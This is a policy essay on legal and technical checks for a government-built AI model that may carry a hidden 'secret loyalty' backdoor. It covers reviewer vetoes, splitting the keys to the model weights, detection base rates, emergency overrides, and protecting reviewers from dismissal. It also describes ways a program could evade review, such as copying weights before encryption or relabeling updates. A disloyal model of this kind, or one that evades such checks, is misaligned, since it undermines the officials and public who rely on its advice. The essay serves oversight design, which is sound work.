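A sponsor can easily withdraw work, as the Pentagon did when it ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' support for the Pentagon's weapons testers. Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current arrangement. This assessment is fair for company-built models.

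Congress could make the centers more useful for reviewing a national model by having GAO commission the review, pay for it and receive the report directly. A center could then supply its cleared experts without reporting to the program's owner. Its sponsoring agreement would have to permit the work and keep the findings from the sponsor until Congress had them. The center's managers might still worry about their budget, because the Pentagon would provide most of the center's income, but they couldn't quietly suppress the report.

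## What power to stop deployment should the reviewer have?

The program could keep using the model even after Congress received the reviewer's unaltered report. For example, a reviewer might find a secret loyalty in the model and brief the leaders of both parties the next day, while the cabinet kept using the model for advice. A law could give the reviewer some power to keep the model switched off. But reviewers of AI models will often be wrong, and the more power they have, the more harm their mistakes will do.

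### What counts as deployment?

Most of the bills now before Congress focus on a model's release, because companies make money by releasing models. A national model might never leave the program's own network, but the program's engineers could still use it to write code, produce training data and grade the next model's answers. A secret loyalty could then spread to the next model before any official outside the program had tested the first one.

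The law should therefore treat every use as deployment except testing on isolated machines. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote before a project's own staff used a model. That is the right idea, but tests tend to turn into work. An engineer might ask the model to improve some training code as a test, then keep the code because it runs faster. A simple rule would address this by barring the program from putting anything an unapproved model produces into another model's training or into the program's software. The reviewer could check the logs to see whether the program had complied.

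### From a complaint to a second key

The weakest power is the right to report a problem, and the program can ignore the report. It may even withhold documents. When Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, refused the federal data protection commissioner access to information, the commissioner's office complained to the Chancellery, which replied that another overseer had priority. The commissioner then sued and lost. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, the court held that the commissioner couldn't enforce these inspection powers through a lawsuit.

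A duty to answer the reviewer's recommendations, like the energy secretary's duty to answer the nuclear safety board, makes them harder to ignore. But the official who must answer can still reject them, and if both the recommendation and the reply are secret, no outsider can judge whose argument was better.

A rule that bars deployment until the reviewer files a report, like the Pentagon's rule for full weapons production, guarantees that someone outside the program knows about a problem before the model goes into use. The program can still deploy a model that failed the review. It can also avoid the rule by calling the deployment a trial, or deny the reviewer what it needs to write a useful report. The reviewer could block deployment indefinitely by never filing, so the law would need a filing deadline that starts once the program has delivered everything the reviewer needs.

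Congress could instead withhold money until someone certifies the model, as it often does with part of an agency's budget. Like any budget cut, this would do more to stop a model from being trained than from being used. Choosing the certifier is also difficult, because a cabinet secretary would be certifying his or her own program, and requiring GAO's approval would invite a challenge under *Bowsher*. Congress could release the money when GAO delivers its report, whatever the report concludes, but that would only be another reporting gate.

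If the law requires the reviewer's consent, the model stays off until the reviewer approves it. Delay then works against the program, because withholding files holds up its own model. The program's best ways around the requirement are to describe a major update as minor, claim an emergency, or resubmit the model until the reviewers get tired of refusing.

A judge could give the consent instead. The United States has a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose federal judges approve secret wiretaps in advance, and the president can't fire them. But they usually hear only the government's side, and they can't test a model by retraining it, so the court would need its own experts. Requiring the program to apply for permission would keep the model out of use until the judge rules. The model would keep running if the reviewer instead had to seek an order to stop it, and the reviewer would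 first need the right to sue, which the German commissioner turned out not to have.

All these powers depend on officials obeying the law. A technical second key would depend less on their obedience. When Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles from the late 1950s, a British officer held one physical key and an American officer held the other. For a model, the program could encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several holders.

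One way to do this uses a straight line. A computer picks a random number *r* and draws the line *f(x) = K + rx*, where *K* is the decryption key. The program receives *f*(1), the reviewer receives *f*(2), and an emergency vault receives *f*(3). Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore *K*, its height at *x* = 0. If *K* = 7 and *r* = 4, the shares are 11, 15 and 19. Someone who knows only that *f*(1) = 11 can't tell which of the many lines through that point is the right one. Real systems do the same arithmetic with enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, which makes a single share useless.

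The server would combine two shares of the key in protected memory, load the model, and erase the key. The shares should expire daily, because otherwise a model that was already running could run for months after the reviewer changed its mind. Retraining would produce a new file that needed a new key, so the program couldn't deploy an updated model without the reviewer.

The program could still cheat by copying the weights before encrypting them. To prevent that, the training chips would have to encrypt every checkpoint from the first day, and a server that both sides had inspected would have to generate the keys. The program could also train a second model elsewhere, or attack the hardware physically, as TEE.fail did. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built such a lock for a frontier model. For the next few years, a second key would be useful alongside a consent rule, but it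 would be a poor substitute.

### Boards that approve secret operations in advance

A program's leaders would probably say that no government can let outsiders veto its secret work. Several governments already do.

In the Netherlands, the two intelligence services need a minister's approval each time they use intrusive powers such as hacking or wiretapping. They may not go ahead unless a three-member board called TIB then finds that the approval was lawful. Two of the board's members have long experience as judges and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the operation is necessary, proportionate, well targeted and the least intrusive option, and whether the paperwork is complete.

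TIB judged 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 (4.5%) unlawful, up from 3.6% the year before. The services revised and resubmitted nearly 70% of the refused requests, and TIB then approved them. TIB never accepted the other 60, which were 1.3% of all requests. Some refusals were for carelessness, such as a missing section, but more than half involved doubts about whether the intrusion was proportionate. Refusing a national model could work similarly. The reviewer would explain what was wrong, and the program would retrain from an earlier checkpoint and resubmit the model.

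TIB once refused a hacking request because the military service hadn't described certain technical risks that TIB already knew about. A board made up only of judges might have approved the request, since nothing in the file was false.

Under Britain's version, called the double lock, a minister issues the most intrusive warrants and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve them. The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by IPCO, the office that supports them. That was about 0.2% of the roughly 7,200 applications they could have refused, or about a twenty-fifth of the Dutch rate. Some of the difference may come from how the two countries count refusals. The British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of these applicants then supplied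 enough information or revised the application. The Netherlands might have counted a few of those cases as refusals.

Low refusal rates could mean that services don't submit requests they expect to lose, or that the reviewers approve almost anything. But the figures do show that requiring prior consent hasn't stopped either country's services from operating.

The British commissioners get technical help from a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. Panel members have joined inspections at all three British intelligence agencies and helped IPCO define which uses of AI it should oversee, but the panel only advises. That may be enough when the main question is whether an operation is legal. But whether a model has a hidden objective is a technical question, so the experts should have votes, as TIB's technical member does.

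The power to refuse consent doesn't guarantee the reviewer access to documents either. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give certain Foreign Office documents to the commissioner who heads the British system, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner received them in September 2024. A law on national models should treat consent as refused while any document is missing.

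Germany's Independent Control Council has reviewed the BND's orders for intercepting foreigners' communications abroad since January 2022. interface's *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* explains that the council's remit has covered only technical surveillance, including hacking into foreigners' computers. A bill that the cabinet adopted in August 2026 would also have the council oversee the domestic intelligence service (Rath 2026, *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*). The same bill would let the BND disable the infrastructure of state-backed hackers or sabotage weapons facilities if the council approved (Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* summarizes the conditions). A government could similarly require a review board's approval before it deploys a classified model.

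The German refusal rate is harder to find out. The council reports at least every six months to a parliamentary panel, but the panel meets in secret, and its public report, *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, 2025), describes its subjects only in general terms.

These boards are an imperfect guide to how a model review would work. They mostly judge written descriptions of what a service plans to do, and a warrant application takes far less time to check than trillions of words of training data. They also rarely have to consider whether the minister who signed the request is the problem.

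### The Dutch retreat from prior approval

The Dutch services argued that prior approval was too rigid for tracking hackers who kept switching servers. The government agreed and proposed a temporary law. Bert Hubert, then TIB's technical member, resigned over the plan in 2022. Under the law, since July 2024, the services no longer need TIB's prior approval to use some powers when investigating countries with offensive cyber programs. Another body, CTIVD, supervises those operations as they run and can give binding orders on some points.

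The temporary law also let ministers appeal TIB's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. TIB received only 70 requests under this law in 2025 and refused three. The defense minister appealed one refusal and won, because TIB had misunderstood how much data the service intended to collect and how it would reduce that amount. An appeal can therefore correct a veto that rests on a factual mistake. But TIB now has to write much longer decisions in case someone appeals, which has delayed approval of some operations under a law meant to speed things up.

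In another case, TIB expected to refuse renewal of an operation that had run for years. It suggested that the service also file the request under the ordinary law, then approved that version immediately, so the operation never stopped. This was a sensible way to avoid damage while an appeal was pending. It also shows how readily a reviewer will help keep a long-running operation going. The reviewer of a national model that half the government relied on would face the same pressure.

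Control during an operation makes some sense for surveillance, because an overseer can stop the operation and order the service to destroy what it collected. The effects of a disloyal model are harder to undo, because officials will have acted on its advice and its successor may have learned from its output. Monitoring is worth having after approval but shouldn't replace it. TIB and CTIVD themselves want a single overseer with binding powers before, during and after an operation, and the Dutch government plans to revise the law by the summer of 2028.

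### Who could block a model under the 2026 bills?

American officials already hold back models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI limited the June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after export controls took Anthropic's models offline. In July the administration cleared the model's broad launch. Congress had not explicitly authorized any of this, and much of the year's legislation is an attempt to decide who should have this authority.

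Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill, as introduced in 2025, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system commercially unless they took part in the program. It appears to require companies to take part in the program but not to pass the assessment.

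Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a second proposal, a bill that would let the government block certain models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that companies could challenge a block in federal court and that nobody had published the bill's text. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

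Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's framework would have the government and outside groups test models continuously but leaves enforcement for later.

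| Proposal | Who could stop a company's model | Ground or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The law itself, if the company stays out of the program | Seems not to require a good result |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government | Model judged unsafe; company may go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | Emergencies; fines up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
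| Cantwell's framework | Not yet decided | Possible civil or criminal penalties |

None of these proposals, as described so far, covers a model the government builds for itself. A contractor that ran one might fall under the Lieu–Moran bill, but its customer would be the same government that issued the order. A fine of $20 million a day would mean little to a federal agency, since one part of the government would be paying another. The homeland security secretary would also have to act against a program the president presumably supported.

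The grounds for blocking don't suit secret loyalties either. A disloyal model isn't out of control, because it is doing what somebody trained it to do. The danger also usually isn't imminent. If a model quietly favored one official in budget memos, a government lawyer might never be able to tell a judge that catastrophe was near.

The Center for American Progress more usefully proposes letting the executive temporarily restrict a company's model, provided that the executive discloses the restriction, courts can review it, and Congress can override it. For a national model, which belongs to the executive, Congress could instead give an outside reviewer the power to restrict it temporarily.

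### How much should one bad result stop?

Suppose 2% of national models have a secret loyalty, and a review detects 75% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Only about 13% of flagged models would then have a secret loyalty, so a single flag would be a weak reason for a permanent veto. The starting numbers are invented, and the detection rate is better than any in AuditBench.

Out of 1,000 models, 20 would have a secret loyalty, and the review would flag 15 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 clean models. So only 15 of the 113 flagged models, or about 13%, would have a secret loyalty. Of the 887 models that passed, 5 would have one, or about 0.6%.

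Suppose a second team reviews each model the first team flagged, and its mistakes are fully independent of the first team's. It would flag about 11 of the 15 disloyal models and 10 of the 98 clean ones. A model flagged by both teams would have about a 53% chance of being disloyal.

Whether that is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model is disloyal, *L* the harm from using a disloyal model for a given period, and *D* the harm from doing without a clean one for the same period. Stopping the model does less harm on average than using it when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *L/D* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

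| What the reviews found | Chance of a secret loyalty | Stop the model if using a disloyal one is at least this many times worse than losing a clean one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 49 |
| One clean result | 0.6% | 176 |
| One flag | 13% | 6.5 |
| One flag, then one clean result | 4% | 24 |
| Two independent flags | 53% | 0.9 |

A ratio of 6.5 seems easy to reach when the delay is a few weeks. A month of disloyal advice to the cabinet could do far more harm than going a month without the newest model in peacetime. One flag should therefore trigger an automatic hold of, say, 30 days while a second team investigates. About 11% of models would be held, so the average delay across all models would be only 3.4 days.

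A permanent veto after one flag would be much harder to defend, since 87% of the vetoed models would be clean. The program would soon have good reason to call the reviewers alarmists, and Congress might abolish the veto before reviewers had used it to stop a model with a real problem.

Two flags would justify keeping the model off until the program had fixed it. But the 53% figure depends heavily on the teams being independent. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the figure would be only about 20%. The second team should therefore come from another organization and, like the paired laboratories, develop its methods separately.

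Requiring two flags also lets more disloyal models through. The first review alone would miss 5 of the 20 disloyal models, while the two-flag rule would miss about 9. If the second team clears a model that the first team flagged, the probability that it is disloyal is still twice what it was before either review. The program could use such a model for low-stakes work while a third team examined it. A clean third result would lower the probability to about 1.2%.

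The starting suspicion matters too. If it were 10% instead of 2%, one flag would raise it to about 45% and two would raise it to 86%. The reviewers and the program will never agree on that starting number, so a veto should also rest on something both can examine. A poisoned document, a trigger that works every time, or a scoring program that rewards praise for the director is much better evidence than a high score on a test. If the reviewers have only the score, they should be able to extend the hold once but not indefinitely. The program should also be able to appeal to a court that has its own technical advisers, since the Dutch appeal shows that even a careful board can misread the facts.

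### How much delay is too much?

A program's leaders would be right to point out that rivals won't wait for a reviewer. TIB, with a staff of 17, handles about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. TIB (2025) reported no delays in 2024, even though its number of decisions had risen by more than 30%. That is encouraging, but a full review of a national model would take 70 days.

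If the program finished a new base model every six months and the review began only after training ended, officials would spend more than a third of the time waiting for the latest model. The reviewer can shorten the wait by starting during training. The data search could begin as soon as the data existed, and a team could retrain early checkpoints while the program trained later ones. After training ended, the reviewer would mainly need to examine the last stages and confirm the hashes. This might take three or four weeks, though nobody has tried it.

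During that time, officials would still have the previous model, which the reviewer had already approved, so waiting would only delay the new model's improvements. The delay could matter a lot if the new model can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the old one can't, but it would matter little for most office work. The program could ask for early approval of one urgent use, such as defending military networks, while the wider review continued.

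### War and the president's override

Some wars will start during a review. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and a president would probably argue that Congress therefore can't let a board decide which tools the military uses in battle. The objection is strong, because few judges would uphold an order to switch off software that was tracking missiles in flight.

But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies, pay for them and make rules for governing them. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills that he said were essential to the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A law requiring approval before the military first relies on a model looks like an ordinary rule about equipment, much like required testing before a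 weapon enters full production. Letting reviewers switch off an approved model in the middle of a battle would be far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Congress should therefore have the reviewer exercise most of its power before first use, and should give the president an emergency override.

The Dutch and British experience suggests how to write one. In an emergency, a Dutch minister can approve an operation orally, and TIB reviews it afterwards. The service may use this procedure only if the operation must start within seven days of the need arising. If TIB then finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected. The services used the procedure for 5.7% of requests in 2023 and 2.9% in 2025. TIB found that they had wrongly claimed urgency four times in 2025, but attached no consequences.

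Emergencies are more common in Britain. In 2024, IPCO counted 264 urgent warrants among 3,058 for intercepting communications (about 9%) and 565 among 3,028 for hacking into equipment (about 19%). Many of these may have been real emergencies, such as kidnappings, but an exception that covers almost a fifth of cases is routine. An override for a national model would need to be much rarer.

The president should have to sign the override personally, naming the model, the purpose, and why the previous approved model won't do. The reviewer, the leaders of both parties in Congress and the relevant committees should receive a copy within 48 hours. The override should expire after 14 days. During that time the program shouldn't be allowed to use the model to train its successor, and the reviewer should receive the complete logs and continue the review.

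Expiry dates have a poor record when presidents can renew them. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because every president since has extended it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to withdraw forces from hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya past the deadline by arguing that the campaign didn't amount to "hostilities". For a national model, the law should allow only the reviewer or a new act of Congress to extend the override, and it should define "use" clearly enough to leave little room for dispute.

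The president would sign the override, which is a weakness if the model is loyal to the president. The law could at least limit the override to unfinished reviews and require an act of Congress to use the model after two independent teams had found a loyalty. A president might still claim constitutional authority to use it, and the courts might take months to decide.

The emergency vault could prevent the president from doing this secretly. It would hold the third share of the decryption key and release it only on the president's signed order, which it would automatically send to the reviewer and to both parties' leaders. Within minutes, the military would have its model and Congress would know about it. The government should also publish the number of overrides each year, as the Dutch and British bodies publish their urgent cases, so that voters could see whether overrides were becoming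 routine.

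## What would keep the reviewers from being dismissed, starved or shut out?

A president who dislikes a reviewer's findings may try to replace the reviewer. For most of a century, Congress tried to prevent this with for-cause protection, which lets the president dismiss certain officials only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give this protection to commissioners who exercise executive power, and any reviewer who could block a national model almost certainly exercises that power. A president can also stop a review without dismissing anyone, by canceling a reviewer's clearance or leaving a seat empty.

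### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but its only procedure for removing them is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent.

Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners, because it thought their work mainly assisted Congress and the courts. Congress later relied on this ruling to protect the members of dozens of boards.

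*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is a closer parallel to the review of a national model, because it concerned an official who investigated the executive branch's own leaders. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors appointed by a special court whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Court upheld the arrangement, partly because an independent counsel was an "inferior officer", meaning one who had limited duties and a superior. Congress let the law expire in 1999, after both parties had come to resent the investigations.

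The Court then began to narrow these exceptions. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it refused to let Congress protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director from dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let President Trump keep Gwynne Wilcox off the National Labor Relations Board during her lawsuit, because the board probably exercised "considerable executive power". Wilcox lost on appeal, and the Court declined to hear her case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

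Trump had also fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to do so. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power at will. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the principle that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the president's control.

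On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A board that reviews AI models has no such tradition. The *Cook* case also shows how a president can try to get around the protection where it survives. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* describes a letter in which Trump told Governor Lisa Cook that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements and declared her removed. Any law that still requires cause for dismissal should also require a hearing before the dismissal takes effect.

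### What for-cause protection is worth now

A for-cause removal rule now offers almost no protection to a board that can block a national model. The majority in *Slaughter* held that control of the executive branch belongs to the president, and a board that can tell the Pentagon which model to switch off shares that control. The board's lawyers could point out that the majority described executive power partly as enforcing laws against private parties, whereas this board would be restraining the government, but that probably wouldn't help.

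A body that only investigates is in a better position. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own work, citing *Buckley*'s distinction between enforcing the law and investigating. But it added that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President". A team that inspects the model and reports to Congress seems to fall within what the Court allows, but a team inside the executive branch that reports to both Congress and the president may not.

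The ruling also leaves doubt about less senior officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court didn't decide whether the president can directly dismiss inferior officers appointed by a department head or a court, or whether Congress can still restrict such dismissals. The next test involves two immigration judges whom the administration fired. The full Federal Circuit, which hears many federal employment appeals, agreed in June to hear their case (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes the case as potentially significant for federal workers generally, which would include the engineers who search a model's training data.

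| Reviewer | Can Congress still require a reason for dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Executive branch board that can block a model | Almost certainly not |
| Executive branch board that only investigates | Unsettled |
| Examiner whom a court or department head appoints | Unsettled |
| Investigator whom Congress appoints and who reports to it | Probably |
| Federal judge with life tenure | Already protected; removal requires impeachment |

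Congress also has to plan for a court striking down the board's protection from dismissal. When judges find a dismissal rule unconstitutional, they usually strike out only that rule and leave the rest of the law in force. If Congress authorized a national model on the condition that a protected board approve it, a court could remove the protection and leave the program running under a board the president could fire at will. Congress could instead write the law so that the authority to deploy the model lapses if the board loses its protection. A president might still claim a constitutional power to use the model, but would then be acting without Congress's permission.

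### The privacy board's 22 months

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest thing the United States has to a cleared reviewer of secret technology. Congress established it in 2004 to check that counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. It can examine secret surveillance and publish reports but can't stop a program.

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out when it urged Congress to intervene. Two of the dismissed members, lawyer Travis LeBlanc and computer scientist Edward Felten, sued.

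The dismissed members won at first, when Judge Reggie Walton ruled on May 21, 2025, that their dismissals were unlawful. The statute doesn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members, but Walton concluded that the president couldn't dismiss them at will because the board was designed as a nonpartisan group of experts (Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). Otherwise, Walton wrote, the members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

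The victory lasted about six weeks, until an appeals court suspended the ruling on July 1 (The Washington Times, 2025). In October the court took the case off its calendar until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Days later, judges on the same court heard arguments over the removal of members from two obscure boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). A decision on how far *Slaughter* reaches may therefore come soon.

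The privacy board has a reasonable case that the law can protect its members from dismissal, because it makes no rules and punishes nobody, but it is part of the executive branch. It also has to show that Congress meant to protect them in the first place. The D.C. Circuit (2025) framed the question as whether Congress had restricted the president's power at all. A new law for AI reviewers should state any restriction explicitly.

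Even a final victory would come too late to help much with reviewing AI. A program that finished a new base model every six months could have trained three in the 22 months after the dismissals.

### The inspectors general who won and stayed fired

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president may dismiss them for almost any reason but must first tell Congress why. After Trump fired two of them in 2020, Congress strengthened the rule, as The Washington Times recounts. Since 2022 the president has had to give 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons".

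On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general by email without notifying Congress. Eight of them sued, led by Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who would have been a natural person to tell about a tampered military model. In September, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to give them their jobs back, according to Government Executive (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could have notified Congress, waited 30 days and fired them again. Reyes wrote that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

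The eight might still have won back pay. But Reyes later paused that part of the case too, to wait for *Slaughter*, and described limits on presidential removal as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", Law & Crime reported.

The notice rule failed because the president faced no consequences for breaking it. For a national model, the law could impose an automatic consequence. If the president dismissed a reviewer, every pending approval would freeze until 30 days after Congress received the reasons. The freeze would not require a judge to find irreparable harm first.

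The notice also shouldn't depend on the person doing the firing. Every week, the reviewers could send both parties' leaders a short signed message confirming that they were still in office and had access. If the message didn't arrive, Congress would know something was wrong. In a secret program, this might be the only way anyone outside found out.

### Losing the clearance but keeping the job

A reviewer without a clearance can't enter the building. The executive branch has controlled clearances almost completely since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Trident submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether its judgment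 about him was right.

A later administration used this control against investigators. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office began examining department lawyers' role in the NSA's warrantless surveillance. President Bush refused its investigators the clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry, although nobody had been fired. The office reopened the inquiry the next year, after a new attorney general arrived and the investigators got their clearances.

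The Trump administration used clearances as a weapon more publicly in 2025. In March Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A federal judge blocked the revocation in December, finding that it was probably retaliation for Zaid's work, but left agencies free to review Zaid's clearance through their normal process. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. They reportedly included Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA scientist who worked on AI, which sets a discouraging precedent for potential technical reviewers.

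In *Egan*, the Court wrote that judges traditionally defer to the executive on such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore bar anyone from revoking a reviewer's clearance without giving written reasons to a panel of three federal judges, who don't need clearances themselves. A president would reply that the Constitution gives presidents control of secrets and that no statute can take it away. Some language in *Egan* also supports that view, so the outcome is hard to predict.

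Sometimes the suspicion will be justified, because a foreign intelligence service would want to recruit a reviewer. The program should therefore be able to remove a suspect from the secure room immediately. A colleague from a list of already cleared people would take over the same day, while the judges examined the evidence. If they found no good reason for the revocation, the first reviewer would return. This would make a false accusation much less useful, because the review would continue with a different reviewer.

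Refusing to admit a reviewer to the program would have the same effect as revoking the reviewer's clearance. The law could settle the need-to-know question in advance by stating that the reviewers' duties require access to everything about the model. Officials could still invent a reason to refuse, as the nuclear safety board discovered. Relying on lawsuits would also be risky. *Slaughter* treats suing on the government's behalf as an executive power, so a congressional investigator given that power might lose the protection that comes from having no executive role. It would be safer for the law to keep the model switched off for as long as officials refuse a reviewer access.

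### Empty seats

A president can disable a board by waiting for its members to leave, as the nuclear safety board's lost quorum shows. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. Employees who challenge a firing now appeal to a board whose members the president can also dismiss. An appeals court upheld one such dismissal in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025)), and the Supreme Court declined to review it the day after the *Slaughter* decision (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

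One common answer is to let members stay after their terms end until someone replaces them. Members of the privacy board may stay for one extra year, while members of the Federal Election Commission may stay indefinitely. Ellen Weintraub's term on that commission ended in 2007, but nobody replaced her, and she was still serving when Trump dismissed her in February 2025. Other members left, and within three months the commission had lost its quorum. Letting members stay protects a board from a president who neglects to nominate anyone, but not from one willing to fire people. It can also keep the same person in office for 18 years beyond the term the Senate approved.

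Congress can also try to protect the reviewers through voting rules. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements and supermajority votes among the options that seem to remain available after *Slaughter*. If too few members are left for a quorum, the board can't act. That helps the government if the board's job is to criticize it, but if the program needs the board's approval, the program has to stop.

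Suppose a five-member board votes three to two against a model, and the president fires two of the opponents. If the law requires only a majority of the remaining members, the next vote is two to one in favor, and the program can deploy the model. The rule suggested earlier would still require four votes even with two seats empty, so the president would have to find two more supporters and get the Senate to confirm them. The federal law that lets presidents temporarily fill many vacant posts doesn't cover the members of most such boards.

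This is probably the best protection for a board that can block a model, because it works even if the president can fire every member. But it also lets the Senate stop the program by refusing to confirm anyone. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Congress could reduce the danger by confirming three alternates in advance, each ready to fill the next empty seat. The president could fire the alternates too, but would then be responsible for the delay.

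The law should also allow only one emergency override for each model. Otherwise a president could empty the board, sign a 14-day override, and sign another when it expired.

The rule has to be weaker for a congressional investigator because, under *Bowsher*, someone whom Congress controls can't hold a veto. The model should stay off only until the investigator's report arrives or its deadline passes. Time shouldn't count toward the deadline while the program withholds access or the executive prevents the investigators from working. It should still count if Congress fails to appoint anyone, since Congress could otherwise block the model by doing nothing.

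### Money and staff

Reviewers with secure jobs can still lose their funding. The Brennan Center reported in June 2026 that the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

Congress tried to solve this problem for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in *Seila Law*, by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills. But the bureau's head has to ask for the money. The administration claimed that it couldn't ask because the Federal Reserve lacked "combined earnings", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*. After a judge rejected this argument, the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, requested $145 million to keep it open through March 2026.

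The administration also tried to lay off most of the bureau's staff. In February 2026 a full appeals court considered whether officials may effectively disable an agency through orders and layoffs without changing the law that created it (Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit hears en banc argument* (2026)). The court later declined to immediately approve a plan to cut about half the remaining staff, and sent it to a trial judge for review first (Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). Lawsuits slowed the cuts, but a small team of AI auditors would survive a long fight less well, because a court couldn't order the six people who knew how to retrain the model to return if they left for better-paid jobs.

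Multiyear funding would help if the money arrived without anyone having to request it. Staffing the 20-person team is assumed to cost $7.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over five years. Congress could pay that in advance into an account that only the reviewers controlled, and set a minimum number of technical staff by law.

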